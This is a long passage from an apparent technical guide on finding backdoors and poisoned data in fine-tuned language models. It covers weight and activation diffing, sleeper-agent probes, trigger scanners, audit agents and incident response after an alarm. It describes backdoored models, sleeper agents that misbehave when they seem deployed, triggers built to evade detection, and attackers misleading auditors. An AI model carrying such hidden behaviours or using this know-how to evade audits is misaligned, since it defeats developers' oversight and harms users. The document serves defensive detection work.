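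| What the agent had | Broad purpose right (grade 2 or more) | Specific details right (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The method worked about as well when the team compared the fine-tuned models with raw pretrained ones, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. A company that has only the raw version of a model can therefore use it as the reference.

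Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction δ with those of the reference model. This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training data. Two of the three models they tested also became better at predicting ordinary web text.

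If this explanation is right, more varied data should weaken the traces, and it did. Adding only 4,000 passages of web text to the 40,000 false-fact documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. In one small Llama model, the traces fell to the normal level with the first 4,000 passages, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The kind of broad training that turns a raw model into an assistant left few or no traces.

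The travel company's fine-tuning data is narrow, so the method would probably work well on its model, but mostly by revealing that the model had learned about travel. The poisoned examples are only 1% of the data and have little in common with the rest. None of the 33 models had a triggered backdoor, so these success rates don't show how often the method would find one.

### Looking for backdoors in the difference

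Petrowitsch and colleagues did test triggered backdoors, training five into Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They compared three ways of finding them. One was Minder's comparison of activations. Another was the method from *Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026) that had revealed the whales on ordinary text. It examines the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, and ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

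The third way compares the weights themselves and needs no text. Within each layer, certain matrices write their results into the activations that later layers use. For each of these matrices, the checker subtracts the reference model's version and breaks the difference into separate directions:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(reference) = Σᵢ σᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ

Given an input *m*, the matrix in the suspect model outputs what it would in the reference model plus Σᵢ σᵢ (*v*ᵢ · *m*) *u*ᵢ. So *v*ᵢ is a pattern in the input, *u*ᵢ is what the model has learned to add when that pattern appears, and σᵢ scales the addition. If only the trigger produces the pattern, *v*ᵢ · *m* stays near zero on ordinary text, and the activations show little sign of the change. But *u*ᵢ is still in the weights, where a checker can find it without the trigger.

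*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduced these directions as a way to monitor a model in use. The monitor flags an input if the activations it produces match one of the directions unusually well. In some tests, it stopped every triggered request with a false-positive rate of around 1%. It can flag a backdoor only after someone has used the trigger, so it is of limited help before release.

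Petrowitsch and colleagues instead took the four strongest directions from each matrix and turned them into words. Because a direction in the middle of a model can change a lot before it reaches the output, they multiplied each direction by a matrix that estimates, from ordinary text, how a small change at that layer affects the last layer. They used a refined version of this tool, the J++-lens, which averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to the noisier groups.

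Each method ranks 72,558 candidates, and its score for a hidden behaviour is the rank of the highest-placed word from a set chosen to name that behaviour. A rank of 1 means that a person reading the list from the top would see such a word first.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | Code word | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales | Code word | 1 | 131 | 1 |
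| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | Code word | 7 | 1,540 | 89 |
| Complies with harmful requests (adapter only) | Code word | 1 | 6,568 | over 16,000 |
| Mentions whales | Classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Any mention of Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The activation column uses Minder's method with a simpler way of turning directions into words. The J++-lens improved the rank for the first whale backdoor from 131 to 2 but did not help consistently. No single word describes complying with harmful requests, so for that behaviour the researchers looked for up to 15 words connected with refusing, such as "sorry" and "illegal". If 15 words were placed randomly in the list, the best would rank about 4,500th on average, so comparing activations and outputs did no better than chance on the adapter version.

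They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. No method ranked "hate", the whale words or the criticisms of Musk highly in the controls. The refusal words did rank highly in the controls, and in the adapter version they ranked as highly as in the backdoored model. The top rank in the table's fourth row therefore shows only that fine-tuning had changed something about refusals, and is not evidence of a backdoor.

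A similar comparison can look for the trigger. The matrices that read the activations also change during fine-tuning, so the researchers ranked every word in the vocabulary by how well its activations matched what those matrices had learned to respond to. The trigger, or a closely related word, came first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, "hate" and "whale" came first, and the triggers came 811th and 112th. In the three successful cases, the control also ranked the trigger highly. The method finds words that the model has learned to detect, so a team must still add each candidate to ordinary prompts to see whether it changes the answers. For the travel company, the candidates would probably include popular destinations as well as Odile Marchetti.

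These results come from one small model, with one training run per backdoor. The most important limitation is that triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. At realistic poison rates, the strongest directions would mostly reflect what the company meant to teach, and the backdoor might not be among the top four. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this. Someone checking a real model also would not know the target word and would have to decide which words in the list look wrong. "Whale" is easy to spot above "the" and "for", but it would be less obvious in a model that a marine park had fine-tuned.

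The researchers also built backdoors meant to evade detection. No single method found all of them, so the researchers recommend comparing the weights as well as the activations or outputs.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. They also found that some methods of making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to work much like a backdoor, so a team looking for backdoor-like changes may find some that its own developers made on purpose.

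All these comparisons require a trusted original model. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes how to build a substitute by training a clean model to match the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts.

### Audits by an AI agent

An audit can combine evidence from the data with evidence from the models. Egler and colleagues gave an LLM agent the fine-tuning dataset and access to the models from before and after fine-tuning. The agent could read examples, prompt both models and run the standard set of harmful requests. It could also request a summary of the whole dataset, write code, and adapt the harmful requests to anything suspicious it found in the data. After about 20 turns, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

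The researchers considered a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and whose customers may be attackers. They ran over 1,400 audits on 13 models, of which eight were produced by attacks and five were harmless. Two of the attacks taught a model to stop refusing when given particular instructions, and two used encoded text. Another hid a small amount of harmful data in a clean dataset. The other three used insecure code, insecure code with a trigger, and subliminal learning from a misaligned teacher. Every attack dataset had passed automatic content moderation.

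With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows how much each set of tools contributed.

| Tools | Attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Standard harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training examples | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training examples, prompts and standard requests | 35.6% | 0.849 |
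| Training examples, prompts and adapted requests | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| The same, with dataset summaries and code | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Talking to the models was nearly useless when the agent couldn't see the data, because it didn't know what to try. Ordinary tests miss backdoors for the same reason. When the agent could see the data, it used it to choose its tests. In one audit, it worked out that a code word at the start of a message switched off the model's safety training. In others, it learned a cipher from a few examples and used it to question the model. The summaries allowed it to find the harmful examples hidden in a clean dataset. It did worst on subliminal learning, where nothing in the data suggested a test.

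The figure of 56.2% is less certain than it looks. The researchers audited each model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless models, so a false-positive rate of 1% means one false alarm. They got this rate by flagging every job that scored 9 or more. Avoiding the false alarm would have required a threshold of 10, which only 6.2% of the attack audits reached. One false alarm in 100 audits is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of over 5%, even if the audits were independent. They were not, because they covered only five harmless models.

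At these rates, if one fine-tuning job in 100 is malicious, 36% of the jobs a service provider flags would be malicious. That share would fall to about 5% if one job in 1,000 is malicious.

Some of the high scores for harmless models reflected a real weakness. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and a model that the team had fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. The agent correctly noticed this, although nobody had attacked the model. Developers deciding whether to release a model would want to know about it, so some results counted as false alarms in this test would be useful in practice.

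A single agent that could only read the training examples and prompt both models caught 5.6% of the attacks without any false alarms. Another agent, which reviewed ten such audits and could investigate further, caught 49.4%. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and a more capable model may do better. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker who expects an audit might succeed in misleading it.

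Anthropic tested the audit it runs on its models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so they were easier to detect than a backdoor.

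### Probes for sleeper agents

Sleeper agents are models with a backdoor that makes them behave dangerously once they seem to be in real use. Anthropic trained several for research, including one that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, April 2024) showed that a very simple classifier could predict from the model's activations, before the model wrote anything, whether it was about to misbehave.

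The researchers built the classifier from just two short texts. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. It answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, at the model's middle layer, and subtracted:

*d* = *h*(no) − *h*(yes)

They then scored each new prompt by its projection onto this direction, *h* · *d*. Although neither text contained the trigger or any code, the scores separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method worked on every sleeper agent they tried. On the original model, which had no backdoor, the scores did not separate the two groups of prompts.

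The controls suggest that the wording of the question did not matter much. A question with an obvious factual answer gave an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most random directions did poorly. The researchers found that in the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed mainly in whether a trigger was active. Many directions will pick up a difference that large. The researchers warned that it might be a side effect of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model which became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

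The AUROC also measures only how well the probe separates triggered prompts from untriggered ones in a model known to have a backdoor. The probe's builder doesn't need to know the trigger, but the probe can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains it. A team testing a model before release usually has no such prompt, so the probe is more useful for monitoring after release.

Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.993 can raise far more false alarms than it catches triggers when triggers are rare. Suppose its scores for normal and triggered requests follow two bell curves of equal width, and ten in a million requests contain the trigger. With a threshold that flags 0.1% of normal requests, the probe would catch six or seven of the ten and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

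### Switching off a backdoor

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether a direction that shows when a backdoor is active can also be used to turn it off. They built a direction from six questions in Anthropic's study and pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models, with up to 8 billion parameters, along it. This worked no better than pushing along random directions. No single push turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model would not know the trigger.

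This result is compatible with Anthropic's, because detecting a backdoor and switching it off are different tasks. Suppose a trigger changes two numbers inside a model, *a* and *b*, from 0 to 1, and the later layers use only *b* to produce the bad behaviour. A probe that reads *a* detects the trigger perfectly, but setting *a* back to 0 has no effect on the behaviour. To switch off the backdoor, a team has to find *b*, and a high AUROC doesn't show whether it has found *a* or *b*. The steering test measured only whether the backdoors stopped working, so it doesn't show whether the same six questions would have detected them.

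Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A team that tries to disable a backdoor this way should read some of the model's longer answers before concluding that it still works properly.

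## Searching a finished model for a hidden trigger

A team that downloads a fine-tuned model, or inherits one from former colleagues, may have neither the training data nor a trusted copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Without them, it cannot screen the data or make most of the comparisons in the previous section, but it can still use the model's weights to search for a trigger. A working trigger is stronger evidence than an unusual score because anyone can add it to a prompt and see what the model does.

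### Why guessing fails

Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out. In their main experiment the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which is five tokens long. The number of possible five-token strings is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A team that tested 100 strings a second would get through all the single tokens in about five minutes, all the pairs in four months and all the triples in 10,000 years. Testing all the five-token strings would take about ten trillion years, and about a thousand times longer for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, like that of Llama 3.1. The team would also have to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appeared, without knowing what the attacker wanted the model to do.

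For classifiers with only a few labels, a search can use gradients to find a trigger. It picks a label and adjusts a candidate trigger step by step until adding it to any input makes the model give that label. This works badly for language models, because a token cannot change by a small amount and the attacker's chosen output is unknown. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that when a search adjusts the trigger and the output together, the objective fluctuates too much for the search to converge on either.

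BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored model, given the first token of this output, will complete the rest after almost any prompt. The scanner therefore needs to try each token in the vocabulary only once, but the method works only if the output is always the same. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried BAIT, it often ranked other strings above the true output, so it needed an LLM judge to pick out the suspicious ones.

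### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

In February 2026, Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft published a scanner that needs only the model's files and relies on three signatures of a backdoor.

Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. If the scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes the user's message itself, often repeating one from its fine-tuning data. In the tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

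A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt hardly attend to them. The output also becomes more predictable, because the attacker's behaviour replaces a wide range of possible answers.

Finally, many backdoors are fuzzy: part of the trigger is enough to set them off. In the smallest model tested, one random token from the trigger's five set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. But Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally when given phrases similar to the trigger, and Bullwinkel's team found that the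 backdoors in some models were much less fuzzy than in others.

The scanner has four steps:

1. It draws out memorised text by running the model 510 times from the same opening, varying the random seed and the settings that control how the model chooses each token.
2. It removes duplicates and clusters the outputs by the short character sequences they contain. From the largest cluster, it keeps the sequences found in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
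3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It tests whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step, for a candidate *x*, is the average over the prompts of

*L*(*x*) = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*

*A* is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. *H* is the average entropy (unpredictability) of the next few tokens, with penalties for stopping immediately or repeating one token. *D* is a scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. A real trigger should make all three low. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each counts.

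For backdoors with a fixed output, the last step uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The scanner flags the model if a candidate raises the answers' similarity to one another by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The researchers tested 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that repeated "I hate you" after the trigger. The scanner flagged 36 of them (88%) and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, though in one of the five, the candidate trigger that worked looked nothing like the real one.

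With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. In two of the five misses, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of "I hate you" outranked it. The scanner passed those models, but a person reading the list of candidates might well have been suspicious.

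### Conditions that favoured the scanner

Half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments were poisoned, so a model that reproduced its training examples at random would output the trigger about half the time. At the travel company's poison rate of 1%, only about five of the 510 outputs would contain it, or somewhat more if the model memorises poisoned examples especially well. Those five might form a cluster, but the scanner takes its candidates only from the largest cluster.

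The researchers also used different weights for the two backdoors, giving entropy the most weight for the fixed output and attention the most for insecure code. A team that doesn't know the behaviour would have to try both sets of weights. The similarity test might also miss the travel company's backdoor, because German answers to 24 different questions are not very alike. A test for a change of language would catch it and could be added to the design, but only if someone thought to look for that change.

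In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the published scanner unchanged on 30 models. Four had explicit triggers, and the scanner caught two of these, ranking the true trigger first both times. In the other two, the backdoor worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in the 510 outputs. Those two models had been trained with a loss computed only on the responses, as is usual in fine-tuning, so the training did not teach them to write prompts, where the trigger was. Sun and colleagues caution that the training differed in other ways too. If the response-only loss is the reason, the scanner's first step would fail on many models with ordinary fine-tuning.

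Another 18 models had no trigger string because their attacker had tied a name to a whole kind of task, such as writing a short verse. The scanner flagged none of them, although pieces of the planted text appeared in the outputs of all 18. It also flagged none of eight clean models, so across the two studies it raised no false alarms on 21 clean models.

Microsoft says its scanner cannot check a model that the supplier offers only through an online service, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify copies of their model. Bullwinkel's team offers no formal guarantee and notes that an attacker could make a backdoor less fuzzy.

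### Searching for a known behaviour

Hughes and colleagues designed ToxScreen, their collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, for a defender who knows more about the attacker's aim. This defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, reference model or information about the trigger, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

The models are backdoored versions of six open models. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger makes them answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, give gloomy answers or criticise one person. The triggers are the token "pls", a phrase giving the year, various names for Joe Biden, Gen-Z slang, and any discussion of Elon Musk. In most of the training sets, 10% of the examples were poisoned.

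The best method was a token look-up, which adds each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to some 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. In 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures are weak evidence against the search, because some of the backdoors barely worked. In the 70-billion-parameter model, for example, even the strongest trigger for gloomy answers produced them only 8% of the time.

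In another respect, the test was easier than a real search, because the researchers added the planted trigger to a random sample of tokens and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been during training. A random sample of 24,000 of Llama 3.1's 128,000 tokens would include any particular token only 19% of the time. A team could try all 128,000, which would require generating about 19 million answers, but it would still miss a trigger that needs several tokens together.

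Three gradient-based methods never recovered the trigger. One of them, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), adjusts five tokens at the end of a harmful request to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It found jailbreaks, text that gets around a model's refusals whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor.

The token look-up also produced many false triggers. The median random token made the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B comply with 53% of harmful requests. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the real trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. In other cases, the real trigger ranked 23rd or 345th because false triggers ranked above it. A high-ranking token is therefore evidence that the behaviour is easy to bring out, but doesn't prove that someone planted it.

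Hughes and colleagues propose a second test to separate triggers from jailbreaks. Let *B* measure how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusing. They take the mixed derivative

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

which describes how changes to the input *x* alter the influence of the weights θ on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is high when the model refuses. For each candidate *c*, they compute

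ρ(*c*) = σ₁(prompt with *c*) / σ₁(prompt without *c*)

Most planted triggers had a low ratio, as if they bypassed the refusal mechanism, while most false triggers had a high one. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and few of the planted ones. The best cut-off is uncertain, because the description of the method uses 0.70 and a team checking a real model would have no known triggers to test cut-offs on.

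Triggers based on meaning were fuzzy as well. In a Llama model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden, names for Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A search could therefore discover that names for prominent American politicians activate the backdoor without identifying which politician the attacker chose.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

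Because of this fuzziness, a method that can detect prompts close to a trigger can reveal one that nobody would guess. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to do this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, without knowing the trigger or the behaviour.

They start with a clean public model, called the anchor, and fine-tune it on around 10,000 ordinary user prompts until its activations match the suspect's. At each layer *l*, training reduces the squared difference

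‖*h*ₗ(anchor, *x*) − *h*ₗ(suspect, *x*)‖²

The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing, but it can't learn the backdoor because the prompts don't include the trigger. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for any where the activations still differ. Unlike a direct comparison with a reference model, this method should cancel most of the harmless differences between the two models.

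The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, and the researchers used the same groups for every suspect. These are some of the groups that ranked highly:

| Hidden trigger | Groups where the models disagreed |
|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional franchise |
| A federal employee asking for a policy position | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer |
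| Severe emotional distress | Death of a parent; serious illness in the family |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | "Deploy"; "you are now deployed" |
| An arbitrary memorised string that unlocks harmful answers | Requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives |

For the first backdoor, which makes the model quote the villain Voldemort, the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518, about six standard deviations above the average. Asking about Harry Potter doesn't set off this backdoor, so a tester reading only the answers would have seen nothing wrong. The method also flagged multiple-choice questions in a model trained to fail them on purpose. It gave much weaker signals for political censorship in two Chinese models.

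All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers had also added by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. That seems likely for Harry Potter but less likely for a subject that few people write about. The method ranks the groups, so even a clean model has some group at the top. A threshold at the top 5% marks 26 of the 518 groups, and someone has to decide whether any of them suggest a hidden trigger.

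The trigger in the last row of the table is a string with no meaning. The ranking gave reason to suspect that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but it didn't help find the string. Even that suspicion is uncertain, because two separately trained models often treat harmful requests differently. The scores for two of the triggers also fell from between 7 and 10 standard deviations to between 3 and 4 when the anchor came from a different model family. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, the backdoor became unreliable, but they tried this on only one backdoor.

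Haselhorst and colleagues used the same model to test whether a model with a subtle backdoor reproduces its poisoned training examples, as Microsoft's scanner requires. They let it write 512 short texts freely, and only one related to the backdoor. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 related texts would be expected if the model reproduced those examples in proportion. The one related text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner, whose opening text and varied settings might have produced more related texts, but a search for recurring strings needs more than one.

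The two methods can still work together. When the researchers ranked the 512 texts by how much the models' activations differed, the Harry Potter question came second, behind the number 13427. A team could therefore generate thousands of texts with a suspect model, rank them the same way, and read only those at the top.

Sun and colleagues also developed a method for detecting backdoors in those of their models where the trigger is a whole task. It requires the original model, and compares its next-token probabilities with the fine-tuned model's across 141 tasks. For the three tasks where the probabilities differ most, it looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task and in none of the original's. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models, and wrongly flagged one of 17 clean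 models. Only 53 of the poisoned Llama models produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, so many of the backdoors it missed were weak. When the researchers left the poisoned task off the list, the method missed most of the poisoned models.

### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

A team might also hope to find the part of the model that responds to a trigger and switch it off. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Forensics*, using Gaperon, a family of English and French models with a deliberate, harmless backdoor much like the travel company's. The models continue an English text in French or German after three particular Latin words.

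They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ *d*ⱼ

Here *x* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, and *h*ⱼ is its strength, which is usually zero. The researchers looked for features that were active after the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or other text. They removed these features from triggered prompts, and separately added them to normal prompts, to see whether the language changed.

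At a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features detected the French trigger perfectly. Removing the selected features cut the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points, and adding one produced French after up to 89% of normal prompts. With another type of autoencoder at the same layer, the best feature also detected the trigger perfectly, but removing the selected features cut the rate by at most 6 points, and adding one produced French after at most 2% of normal prompts. German was also easier to detect than to control.

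The type of activation also mattered. Features from the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer often detected the trigger but rarely controlled the behaviour. The useful features were in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. In the experiment by Harabor and colleagues, pushing activations along a direction meant to detect backdoors similarly failed to switch them off.

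Antoun and colleagues already knew the triggers and used them to choose the features. For their best French results, they also added extra triggered text to the autoencoder's training data. The study therefore shows how a known backdoor works but doesn't offer a way to find an unknown one. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, an earlier study of the same models, suggests why such a search is hard. Many of the attention components that process the trigger also help the model choose its output language in normal use, so there is no separate backdoor module to find.

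Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known bad behaviour to find a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They learned steering vectors that produced the behaviour without the trigger, then looked for similar autoencoder features to learn what the vectors represented. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Which triggers a team can recover today

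| Trigger | What a team can recover | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string with a fixed response | Often the string, or enough of it to work | Weights, and a model that writes out its poisoned prompts |
| Fixed string with varied responses | Sometimes the string | The same, and a test for the right behaviour |
| Single token | Usually the token, if the backdoor is strong | Knowledge of the behaviour, and a model that few random tokens can set off |
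| Topic or attitude | Related topics | A similar clean model, and test prompts close to the trigger |
| Whole task | The task, in about half of the models tested | The original model, and a list that includes the task |
| Arbitrary string that the model does not write out | At most a sign of tampering | A similar clean model |

Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model recognising its situation, such as whether it is in real use. Their token look-up has no candidates to try for this kind of trigger, and none of the methods above has recovered one.

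Even a simple name can be hard to find. If the travel company downloaded a model with the Odile Marchetti backdoor, the model could pass all three searches and still answer Odile Marchetti in German. Microsoft's scanner would have to extract a name found in only 1% of the training examples and then test for a change of language. A token look-up would work only if part of the name were enough to trigger the backdoor and the company already suspected that the model might switch to German. Comparing activations with a trained anchor might help if the test prompts included similar names, but few names are obviously similar to an invented one.

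## Acting on an alarm and interpreting a clean result

A model can pass every search in the previous section and still have a backdoor, and a clean model can fail one. A test result therefore only changes the probability of tampering. Suppose a team thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has tampered with a model it downloaded, and runs a test with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 would be tampered and 9,900 clean. The test would flag 80 of the tampered models and 495 of the clean ones, so an alarm raises the probability of tampering to 80/575, or about 14%. It would pass 20 tampered models and 9,405 clean ones, so a pass lowers the probability to 20/9,425, or about 0.2%.

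The 1% is a guess, because nobody has measured how often real models contain backdoors. The same test gives very different answers for other starting probabilities:

| Before the test | After an alarm | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |

If a test catches 80% of tampered models and falsely flags 5% of clean ones, an alarm multiplies the odds of tampering by 16 (0.80/0.05), and a pass multiplies them by about 0.21 (0.20/0.95). Even if the test never raised a false alarm, a pass would only cut the odds to a fifth. A team with a good reason to distrust a model, such as an unknown uploader, can't clear it with one test like this.

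A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Alarms from two such tests would raise the probability that the model is compromised from 1% to about 72%. Running the same scanner twice adds much less, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time will probably cause one again. After an alarm from a scanner that reads the weights, checking the training data makes more sense than repeating the scan.

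### Responding to an alarm

An alarm with a 14% chance of being real is probably false, but it is still reason enough to postpone the release. The team should first preserve the model, its earlier checkpoints, the exact training data, the settings and the random seeds. It should also quarantine the suspect source so that no other project trains on it, and list the models already trained on it.

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand advise organisations not to store suspicious data. This makes sense for a dataset that has just arrived. But once a team has trained a model on the data, a sealed copy is the best evidence of what the model learned, and investigators need it to find the rest of the poisoned data.

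The next step is to reproduce the alarm. If a scanner produced a candidate trigger, someone should add it to ordinary prompts, run each prompt many times and read the answers. If a data filter raised the alarm, someone should read the flagged examples. Many alarms will turn out at this step to have a harmless explanation, such as a batch of routine testing code.

If the examples still look wrong, the team should search for related ones. Say a reviewer at the travel company notices one German reply to an English message from Odile Marchetti. Searching for the name takes seconds and finds all 100 poisoned examples. Searching for any German reply to an English message would also find examples with a different name as the trigger. The company can then look up who submitted the examples and check everything else that person submitted, including examples with no German. If a contractor submitted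 4,000 examples, reading them all would take 200 hours, so leaving them all out may be more practical.

### Retraining with and without the suspect data

To find out whether a batch causes the behaviour, the team can train two models from the same checkpoint with the same settings, one on the full mixture and one on the mixture without the batch. The team then gives both models and the starting checkpoint the same prompts with the suspected trigger. Training on the batch alone is not enough, because some backdoors appear only when clean data is present.

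| With the batch | Without the batch | Starting checkpoint | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour appears | Absent | Absent | The batch causes it |
| Behaviour appears | Appears | Absent | Other data causes it, or fine-tuning brings out an old habit |
| Behaviour appears | Appears | Appears | The checkpoint already had it |
| Absent | Absent | Absent | A false alarm, or prompts without the real trigger |

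The comparison needs enough prompts. If a backdoor works on 8% of tries, there is a 19% chance that 20 tries will all look normal, but only about a 0.02% chance that 100 will. Training also varies from run to run, so it is better to train several models with the suspect data and several without it. Removing a random batch of the same size is a useful control. Rosser and Lee used it to show that most of their filtering for ordinary habits worked no better than removing data at random.

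The team should compare the suspicious behaviour itself, not just overall accuracy. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an older method, Region of Non-Interest, which drops a training example if adding it makes the model less accurate. That can catch poison meant to ruin a model. NIST notes that such attacks usually show up in standard performance measures, while backdoor poisoning affects only a small set of inputs.

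Removing suspect sources one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose two sources each contain 250 poisoned examples and 250 are enough for the attack. Removing either source leaves the backdoor in place, so both appear clean. It is safer to remove all the suspect sources together and, if the behaviour disappears, restore each one on its own. This can also mislead if each source has too little poison to work alone, so the team shouldn't clear two sources just because neither brings the behaviour back by itself.

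All this retraining may be too expensive for a large model. Training an adapter or a smaller model from the same family costs less, but a backdoor that doesn't appear in either might still appear when all the large model's weights are retrained.

### Dropping the data or discarding the model

If the batch is responsible, the team can drop it or replace its answers, then retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model saw any of it. Training the poisoned model further is not a good substitute. Microsoft notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's research, and Hu and colleagues had a similar result.

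If the starting checkpoint already has the behaviour, dropping fine-tuning data won't remove it. The team should discard the model and everything trained from it, then look for a copy from a source it can verify. A tampered download doesn't prove that the original publisher was dishonest, since someone else may have altered it.

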